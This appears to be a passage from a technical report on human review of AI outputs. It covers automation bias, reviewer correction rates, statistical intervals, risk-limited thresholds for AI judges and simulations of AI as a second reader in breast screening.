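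When first opinions were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI rather than a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that radiologists scrutinise an AI more closely than a colleague, but in half of the cases the second readers did not know whose marks they were looking at. Another possible explanation is that the AI's errors were easier to spot. Many of its false alarms marked harmless calcium deposits, and second readers removed 63% of the marks on large deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

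Randomly disclosing the source is a better test of attitudes. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 13.6% of examinations when they did not know the source and in 19.1% when they did, a significant difference. These percentages are shares of all examinations rather than of errors, so they are not values of c. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but their test statistic matches two groups of 440 examinations, which is the whole sample, including the cases first read by radiologists. The result therefore shows that readers made more corrections when they knew the source, but not that the effect was specific to AI.

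Despite closer scrutiny from second readers, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised many more false alarms and second readers removed only some of them. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, all in cases it had read first. The high share of cancers may have made the readers more alert than they would be in ordinary screening.

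People can also reject good advice for reasons that have little to do with the case. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested how concern for one's image affects the use of AI. Participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate, but concern for their image made them follow it 4.5 percentage points less often and lowered their performance by 2.7 points, to 78.2%. The answers they substituted for the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time.

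AI assistance worked well in a study of court paperwork. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment, but staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to check debt-collection cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and quoted the relevant passages, with links to their pages.

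Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations where unaided students got the answer right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, which was not a significant difference. The largest gains were on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, where checking a quotation is much quicker than finding it.

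The study is limited evidence about a pipeline for two reasons. The students had ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four. More importantly, the assistant advised on every case and was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Reviewers in a pipeline see the cases on which the AI is least reliable, so its advice is less useful to them. Assistance also doesn't always save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara gave annotators a language model's suggestions on subjective questions, and the annotators worked no faster but felt more confident.

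### Rare errors, fatigue and loss of skill

Even a reviewer who never sees the AI's answer may be affected by how often flagged cases contain an error. People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a systematic bias in labeling rare events such as fraud, defects or medical abnormalities. It reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where a crowd labels medical data, and warns that the missed cases can distort the training of later models.

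If errors are the rare target, c depends on flag precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Suppose the model in the running example improves, so that only 200 of the 2,000 flagged answers are wrong instead of 700. With the old rates of c = 80% and h = 5%, reviewers would correct 160 errors and spoil 90 right answers, a net gain of 70. But if reviewers now expect most answers to be right, c might fall to 60% and h to 3%. They would then correct 120 errors and spoil 54 right answers, a net gain of 66. Final accuracy would barely change, so tracking it alone would not reveal that the number of flagged errors getting through had doubled from 40 to 80.

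The effect may not run in the same direction for every task. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, participants recognised a class better when it was rare. The default-judgment study fits the usual pattern, since unaided students caught 91% of the 32 defects about the date of the last payment but only three of the six about who had owned the debt. However, those requirements also differ in difficulty, and six defects are very few. It is safest to measure c at the flag precision that reviewers will meet in practice.

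Evidence on fatigue is also mixed. Mou and colleagues cite an 11-point drop in radiologists' specificity between early and late morning. Such a drop would raise a pipeline's h on healthy patients whom the AI had correctly cleared. Performance does not always decline in shorter sessions. In the first stage of a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants became faster, and possibly more accurate, after about 25 statements. A half-hour test therefore cannot show how reviewers perform at the end of a working day.

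Reviewers may also lose skill, or fail to gain it, when an AI does part of the work. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) studied 78 professional video annotators with an average of 21 months' experience. One group worked without AI, one reviewed the output of a "restrained" AI, which marked only fairly certain detections, and one reviewed the output of a "zealous" AI, which was designed to miss as little as possible. When the researchers then took the AI away, they found a negative training effect among those who had worked with the restrained version. The study covered a single project, so it cannot show how much skill people lose over years, but it is a reason not to assume that correction rates measured before launch will last, or that reviewers could take over all the cases if the AI failed.

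### Measuring human accuracy at each AI score

Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to include many of these reactions in a projection without explaining them. They measure V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly when shown x, the AI's calibrated probability that the statement is true. Trust, overconfidence and reduced effort all affect V(x), so a designer who has measured it does not need to estimate each one separately.

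At a score of x, the AI's own accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calibrate the AI's scores on cases with known answers.
2. Show reviewers a random sample of cases with their scores, and record how often they are right at each score.
3. Send a case to a reviewer if V(x) is higher than the AI's own accuracy at that score, and accept the AI's answer otherwise.
4. Average the resulting accuracy over all the scores the AI produces.

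In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 members of the US public each judged 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and were shown the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best available in 2024. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

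The researchers used V to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested them on new participants. The AI alone was 73.3% accurate.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Realised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people see its score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, people do not see its score on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
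| People decide everything and see one of three rounded scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. In the two designs where the AI decided some statements, participants judged only the rest, and the researchers calculated the AI's share of the accuracy from its calibrated scores. This makes close agreement easier in those two rows.

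In a sample of 5,000 statements, the best design sent about 45% to people, who were right on roughly 64% of them. A projection that assumed perfect experts would have overstated the design's accuracy by about 16 points, giving over 90% instead of 75%. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real service.

The experiment also shows when accuracy rates from unaided reviewers are good enough to use in a projection. On statements the AI rated as probably false, with scores below 40%, unaided people were right 61% of the time, while people who saw a rounded score were right 73% of the time. Above 68%, the figures were 74% and 78%. For scores in between, unaided accuracy was 64%, the same as V predicted for people who saw the score. A pipeline that flags low-confidence cases sends mostly this middle group to review, so an unaided test might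 have worked well. A pipeline that flags cases with high risk scores would need a test in which reviewers see the score.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer words it or which cases the AI handles alone. This was not quite true. People who saw no score did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for them. The assumption would fail badly if the AI and the reviewers relied on exactly the same information.

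People's main mistake was to trust their own judgement too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. In earlier work, they found the reverse among professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but judged their own ability fairly well. V measured on one group may therefore be wrong for another.

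The August 2026 version of the paper applies the same V to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was 86.4% accurate. The best design would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o in the same sample. The calculation assumes that a statement Sol rates at 50% is no harder for people than one GPT-4o rated at 50%. If Sol's doubtful statements are harder, people would add even less.

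### What the designer can change

Hiding the AI's answer is the simplest protection against automation bias. In the fact-checking experiment, this made almost no difference to accuracy on doubtful statements (74.7% versus 74.9%). But when people had to judge every statement, including those on which the AI had useful information, hiding the score lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 68.9%. Jabbour and colleagues' results are a reason to avoid telling reviewers that the AI has abstained, or at least to train them in what an abstention means. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training might prevent the missed treatments, but they did not test it. Mixing in some randomly chosen cases, as DWP does, makes it harder for reviewers to infer anything from being sent a case.

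A compromise is to have reviewers decide blind and then show them the AI's answer. Dong and colleagues did this, and on scores they had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's ratings. The gain may be smaller than that, because the researcher who set the reference ratings had read the AI's comments. Against the experts' own blind consensus, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the gain could also come from having a second look, since no group rated the videos twice without AI. Two rounds of judgement take longer than one, which matters when review time is limited, but they give the designer a record of what each reviewer thought before and after seeing the AI's answer. The designer can use it to count how often the AI's answer turned a right decision into a wrong one.

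If reviewers see the answer from the start, it helps to give them something they can check. The quotations in the default-judgment study are a good model, although Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without them, so their effect is unknown. Accepting and rejecting an answer should also take similar amounts of work. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant typing a new figure. A designer could ask for a short reason in both cases, but the experiment did not test this. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already doing their best.

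A team can measure c with planted errors, also called seeded errors. It inserts wrong AI answers in cases where it knows the right answer, and counts how many the reviewers correct in their final answers. It must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on the results. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of mistyped digits but 31% of misapplied rules, so a team that planted only typing mistakes could greatly overestimate c.

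The evidence that planted errors keep reviewers alert is weaker. Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the next seven. Repeated errors over a longer period might work better, particularly if reviewers learn afterwards what they missed. But planting many errors can also distort the measurement, because reviewers who meet errors more often may catch more of them than they would in an ordinary week. If 200 of 2,000 flagged answers are wrong, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of errors from 10% to about 14%.

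## How many labelled cases a projection needs

Measuring the reviewers directly replaces guesses with counts, but the counts may be small. Suppose a team tries the pipeline from the running example on a pilot of 500 cases instead of 10,000. The system accepts 400 AI answers, of which 15 are wrong, and flags the other 100 cases. The AI was wrong on 35 of these, and the reviewers correct 28 of its errors. They change three of the 65 flagged answers that were right to wrong ones. The pipeline ends with 475 right answers out of 500, a final accuracy of 95%.

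Another 500 cases would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. If the team repeated the pilot many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The *exact binomial* (Clopper–Pearson) interval is reliable even for small counts. Its upper end is the true rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which a count as high, or higher, would have a 2.5% chance.

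| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on accepted cases | 15 of 400 | 3.75% | 2.1% to 6.1% |
| Flag precision (r) | 35 of 100 | 35% | 25.7% to 45.2% |
| Correction rate (c) | 28 of 35 | 80% | 63.1% to 91.6% |
| False-correction rate (h) | 3 of 65 | 4.6% | 1.0% to 12.9% |
| Final accuracy | 475 of 500 | 95.0% | 92.7% to 96.7% |

### From the separate rates to final accuracy

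When all the rates come from the same pilot, the team can count the right final answers, as in the last row. Combining the worst ends of the intervals for accepted errors, c and h would give an accuracy of 90.8%, and combining the best ends would give 97.6%. That range is too wide, because the pilot's rates are unlikely to all be off in the same direction.

Often c and h come from a separate test of the reviewers, so there are no final answers to count. The team can instead add up the uncertainty that each rate contributes. A rate p measured on n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Multiplying this by the rate's effect on final accuracy gives the rate's contribution.

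| Rate | Standard error (points) | Effect of a one-point change | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on accepted cases | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Correction rate | 6.8 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| False-correction rate | 2.6 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Flag precision | 4.8 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Adding the squares of the contributions and taking the square root gives a combined standard error of 0.97 points, and a 95% margin of about 1.9 points either way. The correction rate is the least certain of the four, but it applies to only 7% of cases, so it contributes less than the error rate on accepted cases, which applies to 80%. Labelling 100 more flagged cases would still narrow the margin slightly more than labelling 100 more accepted ones (to 1.7 points rather than 1.8), because the pilot has so few flagged cases.

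Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. At a final accuracy of 95%, a margin of two points takes about 460 cases, one point takes about 1,800 and half a point takes about 7,300. To estimate c to within five points, a team needs about 246 flagged AI errors. At a flag precision of 35% and a review share of 20%, it would need a random sample of about 3,500 cases to find that many. If it drew extra cases from the flagged group alone, it would need about 700.

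The pilot measures the accuracy lost to imperfect review more precisely than the separate accuracy intervals suggest. With perfect experts, its projected accuracy would be 97%, with an interval of 95.1% to 98.3%, which overlaps the interval for the measured 95%. The difference is still clear, because both figures come from the same 500 cases and differ only by the ten flagged cases that left review with a wrong answer. Those ten are 2% of the cases, with an interval of 1.0% to 3.6%, so review in this pilot clearly falls short of perfect.

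### When the sample contains no errors

If a team checks n accepted cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be up to about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. This shortcut is known as the *rule of three*. It works because the chance of seeing no errors at a true rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3 ÷ n. With 100 error-free cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

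To claim an error rate below 1%, the team needs 299 accepted cases without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If it finds one error, it needs 473 cases, and with two errors it needs 628. These figures follow from the general formula for an exact upper bound, which Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use to decide when to accept an AI's verdicts:

upper bound = BetaInv(0.95; errors + 1, cases − errors).

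BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets can calculate. The bound is one-sided, which suits claims that a rate is below some limit and makes it a little tighter than the upper end of a two-sided interval. For 15 errors in 400 cases, the bound is 5.7%, so the pilot cannot support a claim that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, even though the observed rate was 3.75%. That claim would have required 12 or fewer errors.

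A team should also plan for the chance that a good system fails such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 299 cases has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 74%. A good system is more likely to pass a test that uses a larger sample and allows a few errors.

### Choosing the threshold on the same cases

All these intervals assume that the team fixed the threshold before looking at the results. If the team tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, it tends to pick one that did well on that sample partly by chance. Suppose ten versions of a system all have a true error rate of 3.75%, and the team tests each on 400 accepted cases. If the results are independent, the lowest measured error rate will be about 2.3% on average. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, so choosing among them causes less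 bias. The bias grows when the team also tries different models, prompts and confidence scores.

A related mistake is to choose the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate is within the limit, which leaves no margin for chance. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this practice on AI judges, language models that choose the better of two answers or summaries. Across three judges and three data sets, the chosen threshold met its target on new cases in 47% to 79% of runs, and in most tests the figure was close to half. These figures exclude one judge on one data set, where the threshold accepted almost no cases.

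The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure accuracy on the rest, but this leaves fewer cases for each job. *Cross-fitting* reduces this problem. The team splits the sample into, say, five parts, chooses a threshold on four of them, and measures the errors on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every case then contributes to the estimate, and no case is tested with a threshold it was used to choose. The result estimates how well the selection procedure works on average, not how well the team's final threshold works.

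A confidence score trained on the team's labelled cases should also be tested on cases left out of its training. Badshah and colleagues trained such scores on four fifths of their sample at a time and applied each to the remaining fifth. With errors limited to 10% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, one trained score let the judge accept 44% of cases, compared with 4% using the model's own uncertainty. Improving the score can therefore help more than labelling more cases.

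### Fixing a risk limit in advance

Another approach is to fix the highest acceptable error rate first, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for photographs. Jung and colleagues do this for AI judges, counting an error when the judge disagrees with the human preference. With a limit of 10% and a 10% chance of failure, the procedure for one judge is:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases with human preferences. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500. If several people rated a case, the majority decides.
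2. Run the judge on each case and record its choice and its confidence.
3. Start with a very high threshold. Count the cases above it and the disagreements among them, and calculate a 90% upper bound on the disagreement rate.
4. If the bound is within 10%, lower the threshold a little and repeat.
5. Stop the first time the bound exceeds 10%, and keep the last threshold that passed.
6. On new cases, accept the judge's choice above that threshold and escalate the rest.

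For example, suppose that at a threshold of 0.90 the judge accepts 200 calibration cases and disagrees with people on 12. The disagreement rate is 6% and its upper bound is 8.8%, which is under the 10% limit, so the threshold passes. At 0.85, the judge accepts 260 cases and disagrees on 21. The rate is 8.1%, but its upper bound is 10.7%, so the procedure stops and keeps 0.90. The starting threshold must accept at least 22 cases, because with fewer the upper bound would be over 10% even if there were no disagreements.

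Testing many thresholds normally requires a stricter bound for each, but stopping at the first failure makes this unnecessary. The procedure can end on a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

Jung and colleagues use a cascade of three judges. The cheapest goes first and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one, which may pass them to the strongest. Each judge gets a third of the permitted chance of failure. To estimate a judge's confidence, they use a method called *simulated annotators*: they show the judge examples of different people's preferences, ask it to predict what each person would choose, and average the predicted probabilities.

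The method met its target about as often as promised. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, it met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and accepted 56% of cases. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, it met the target in 91.0% of splits and accepted 63% of cases. The judges, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are now old, but the statistical argument does not depend on which model is the judge.

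### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the average over accepted cases, so any one accepted answer, or a whole group of similar ones, can have a much higher chance of error than the limit. It also does not fix how many cases the judge will accept, or cover the accuracy of the people who decide the rest. Those cases may be harder for people too. When Jung and colleagues had three to five people rate each chatbot comparison, on average 90% of raters agreed with the majority on cases the judge accepted, but only 82% on cases where it abstained.

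The guarantee covers agreement with the reference standard, which may be wrong. Badshah and colleagues used a language model to check whether each answer matched a reference answer, and calibrated their judges against its results. On one set of factual questions, with an error limit of 15%, the judge could accept 56% of cases. When the standard required identical wording, the judge could accept none, because correct answers in different words counted as wrong.

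*Trust or Escalate* guarantees that at least 90% of calibration sets will produce a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) guarantees only that the error rate will be within the limit when averaged over calibration sets. It requires that the number of errors plus one not exceed the limit multiplied by the number of accepted cases. With 400 accepted cases and a 10% limit, this rule allows 39 errors, while the bound in *Trust or Escalate* allows 31. The looser rule accepts more cases, and observed error rates averaged 9.7% to 9.9%. With an average so close to 10%, many individual calibration sets probably led to a rate above 10%, so the stronger guarantee is more useful to a company that calibrates its pipeline only once.

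Badshah and colleagues' other method, which judges factual answers, lets an uncertain judge search the web before it passes a case to a person. The method tries many pairs of thresholds, one threshold for each stage, and an exact bound for a single pair does not account for that selection. A strict correction restores the guarantee but can greatly reduce the share of accepted cases. With a 20% error limit, it cut that share from 82% to 5% on one data set and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is far stricter than necessary because it treats thousands of nearly identical pairs as separate tests. Without it, average error rates stayed within the limits, but averages do not show how often individual calibrations failed.

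With a smaller calibration set, the judge mainly accepts fewer cases. On HotpotQA, with the same 20% limit and no correction, it accepted 55% of cases after calibration on 200 examples, 74% after 1,000 and 77% after 1,500. If people review everything else, the review share is 45%, 26% and 23%. The first 800 extra labels could therefore quickly save more work in reviews than they took to produce, while the last 500 would take longer to do so.

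Later tests of *Trust or Escalate* found much lower success rates. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran it with newer judges and trained a small network to give better confidence scores. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had judges choose the best of several answers instead of the better of two. Their two-stage method first makes a shortlist that should contain people's favourite 90% of the time, then picks an answer from it if confidence is high enough that the pick should be right 90% of the time. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. All the methods in the table were designed to meet their targets in at least 90% of runs.

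| Test | Target agreement | Cases accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, three data sets | 80% to 90% | 43% to 63% | 90% to 91% |
| The same method, run by Jin and colleagues | 85% | 31% to 85% | 37% to 91% |
| Jin and colleagues' trained score | 85% | 37% to 85% | 43% to 95% |
| Li and colleagues, ten answers, one stage | 81% | 21% to 58% | 48% to 79% |
| Li and colleagues, ten answers, two stages | 81% | 34% to 72% | 90% to 97% |

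Both papers attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement, but this explanation is doubtful. A badly ordered score should make the procedure stop early and accept few cases, but not break the guarantee, since a failure still requires the first risky threshold to pass. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, which used the judge's own probability as its confidence, the cascade accepted 59% of cases and met the target in none of 1,000 runs. Chance cannot explain that result if the calibration and test cases are random parts of the same data, so a difference in how Jin and colleagues implemented the procedure seems more likely.

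The two-stage method may also have succeeded partly because of a wide margin, as its average agreement was between 82% and 90% for a target of 81%. Its combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable on the cases where the judge is confident as it is overall. Whatever caused the failures, a team that adopts any of these methods should test its chosen threshold on labelled cases it has set aside.

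### Combining human labels with AI ratings

Human labels cost more than AI ratings, so a team can have an AI judge rate every final answer and have people check a random sample. The team averages the AI's ratings, then adds the mean difference between the human and AI ratings in the sample (human minus AI). Suppose the judge marks 93% of 2,000 answers as right. People check 65 of them, accepting two that the judge rejected and rejecting one that it accepted. The mean difference is (2 − 1) ÷ 65, or about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 94.5%. Because the sample is random, the corrected estimate is valid even if the judge is poor.

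Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels such a design needs. Let n₀ be the number that the team would need without AI ratings, N the number of answers the AI rates, and R² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the best prediction of them from the AI's. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

human labels needed = n₀ × (1 − R²) ÷ (1 − R² × n₀ ÷ N).

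With n₀ = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.7, the team needs 65 human labels. Having the AI judge rate more answers can reduce that number only to n₀ × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. If the judge's ratings carry no information, R² is zero and the team needs all 200.

An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach when errors are rare. If a pipeline's final accuracy is 95% and a judge accepts 97% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the judge's verdict is correct on about 96% of answers, but R² is only 0.44. The team would then need about 286 human labels plus 10,000 AI ratings to match 500 human labels alone. The formula also holds only if the team first converts the judge's verdicts into the best prediction of the human rating. Using the raw verdicts, as in the example above, saves fewer human labels.

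Kim warns that a small pilot may overestimate R². If a team plans for an R² of 0.7 and collects 65 labels, but the true value is 0.5, the estimate will be only as precise as one from 126 human labels instead of the planned 200. Planning with a low value of R² is safer.

If the AI's ratings are more reliable for some kinds of case, people can check fewer of those. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 cases, where R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes at least 94 labels, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is small. A bad split can take many more. With 150 labels from the first group and 45 from the second, the precision is the same but the total is 195, about twice the minimum.

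Choi and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about AI judges. They use human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, then correct its verdicts with the formula described earlier. On a text benchmark, only six of 56 pairings of a judge with a model needed fewer human labels than checking answers directly, and on a benchmark with images none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. This is compatible with Kim's result because in Kim's design each human label also counts as a direct measurement of accuracy, so a weak judge reduces the number of labels needed only slightly but does not increase it.

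Choi and colleagues also tested a design that needs no judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence, drew 200 at random across the groups, and weighted each group by its true size. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers belonged to a few large groups. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping helps only modestly, and a poor allocation is worse than not grouping at all.

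An accuracy estimate needs weights when a team deliberately labels a larger share of the difficult cases. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used two AI judges to rate 3,000 answers to financial questions. The judges disagreed on 252 answers, and one of the paper's authors labelled all of those plus 252 of the 2,748 on which they agreed. Each label from the second group stands for about 11 answers. With these weights, the better judge matched the human label on 91.4% of answers. Without them, it would have been roughly 77%, because the disagreements made up half of the labels but only 8.4% of the answers.

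More labels cannot resolve cases on which experts really disagree. If experts split 60 to 40, no judge can match a randomly chosen expert more than 60% of the time. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty caused by this disagreement from uncertainty caused by the judge's lack of information, which labels can reduce. A GPT-5.6 model predicted how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 pairs of sentences. Extra labels for the tenth of items where the second kind of uncertainty seemed greatest removed 83% more error than extra labels for the items with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. These rules improve the estimates for individual items, but estimating the pipeline's overall accuracy still requires a random sample.

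### Clusters, subgroups and changes in the case mix

The intervals so far treat every case as independent. Cases often come in clusters, such as ten scans of one patient, and if the AI misreads one scan it is more likely to misread the others. With m cases in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If the 500 pilot cases come from 50 patients and the within-patient correlation ρ is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 179 independent cases, and the margin of error on final accuracy grows from 1.9 to 3.2 points. Adding patients helps much more than adding scans of the same patients. To account for this correlation in the interval, the team can repeatedly resample whole patients at random and measure how much the estimate varies.

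Cases handled by the same reviewer also form a cluster. If two reviewers produced the 28 corrections in the pilot, the interval of 63% to 92% shows how those two would do on more cases, but it is weak evidence of how the ten people who will staff the live pipeline would do. A pilot in which ten reviewers each handle ten flagged cases is more informative than one in which two reviewers each handle 50.

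A sample large enough for the whole pipeline can be far too small for a subgroup. A language that accounts for a tenth of the pilot has 50 cases, of which perhaps four are flagged AI errors. If the reviewers correct three of the four, the interval for c runs from 19% to 99%. Rare classes have the same problem. If 2% of cases are positive, the pilot contains about ten of them, and finding nine gives an interval for sensitivity from 55% to nearly 100%. To measure a sensitivity of 85% to within five points, the team needs 196 positive cases, or about 9,800 random ones. It can label fewer cases by oversampling those most likely to be positive and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

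Weighting also makes an estimate less precise. Suppose a pilot has 250 cases in each of two languages, but 90% of live cases are in one of them. Weighting the pilot to match the live mix corrects the estimate, but the 500 cases then give only about as much precision as 305 drawn at random from live cases, because the second language contributes half of the labels but only a tenth of the result.

Weights can only correct differences the team knows about. Some methods have kept working after mild changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, most of the results had changed but error rates stayed within the limits. They still advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge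 or the model it judges.

A larger change in the mix of cases can make the pilot's interval useless. Suppose 90% of accepted cases in the pilot are routine, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are in a new format, with an error rate of 19.5%. The pilot's overall error rate is then 3.75%. If the new format grows to 30% of accepted cases after launch, the overall rate rises to about 7.3%, which is outside the pilot's interval. A pilot of 50,000 cases would only have given a narrower interval around the old rate, so the team can discover the change only by sampling live cases.

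## Projected and actual results in breast screening

Breast screening offers the most detailed check on these projections, because researchers first simulated the human decisions and then asked real readers to make them. Many national programmes, including the UK's, use *double reading*, in which two readers examine each mammogram and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. When they disagree, a third reader or a panel makes the final decision, a step called *arbitration*. Some centres also arbitrate recalls that both readers agree on.

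This section mostly concerns a design in which AI replaces the second reader. The structure resembles the pipelines described so far, except that a person still reads every scan. If the reader and the AI both clear a scan, nobody looks at it again. If they disagree, the case goes to the arbitrators, who act as the expert reviewers.

Projecting the results requires predicting what those arbitrators would decide, but the records often contain no arbitration decision. For example, if both original readers cleared a scan that the AI would have recalled, the scan never went to arbitration.

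Measured sensitivity also depends heavily on which cancers the reference standard counts. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a woman sent home may have a cancer that nobody saw. Researchers therefore follow women for years and count *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds, and sometimes *next-round cancers*, which the next screening finds. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 women. Its sensitivity was 91% when they counted only cancers found at the original screening and 54% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

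### How simulations filled in the missing decisions

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated double reading with AI on 275,900 past mammography cases from the UK and Hungary. The simulation combined the first reader's recorded opinion with the output of an AI made by Kheiron, a company that employed several of the researchers. When the two disagreed, the simulation used the historical arbitration decision if there was one. Otherwise it used the second reader's opinion, which in those cases matched the first reader's.

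Under this rule, the simulated pipeline can never detect a cancer that both original readers missed. If the AI recalls a woman whom both readers cleared, the records contain no arbitration, so the simulation uses the readers' decision. This also removes every false alarm that the AI raises alone, as a perfect arbitrator would. The projected results were therefore modest. At the UK sites, sensitivity was 83.9% with AI and 86.1% with two human readers, and specificity was 97.1% either way. At the Hungarian sites, sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.5% with AI, while specificity rose from 94.7% to 95.8%.

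In 2024, an Australian team simulated arbitration differently, using 149,105 screening episodes from the state of Victoria. Among the cases that reached them, the state's real third readers had recognised 97.5% of cancers and cleared 56.3% of healthy women. The simulation settled each disagreement with a random decision drawn at those average rates. The team objected to reusing an earlier reader's opinion because a cancer that is hard for one reader tends to be hard for the other too.

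They compared several ways of using the AI:

| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI replaces one of the two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| AI alone decides the clearest cases, two readers take the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| One reader for the 90% of cases with the lowest AI scores, two for the rest | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

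The team then added automation bias by having the simulated reader switch to the AI's answer in some share of disagreements, whether or not it was right. With AI as the second reader, the pathway remained at least as sensitive as current practice until arbitrators switched in about 30% of disagreements. The team also simulated readers who switched only when the AI was right, or only when it was wrong. All of these simulations moved people towards the AI, so none covered arbitrators who dismiss the AI's recalls more readily than a colleague's.

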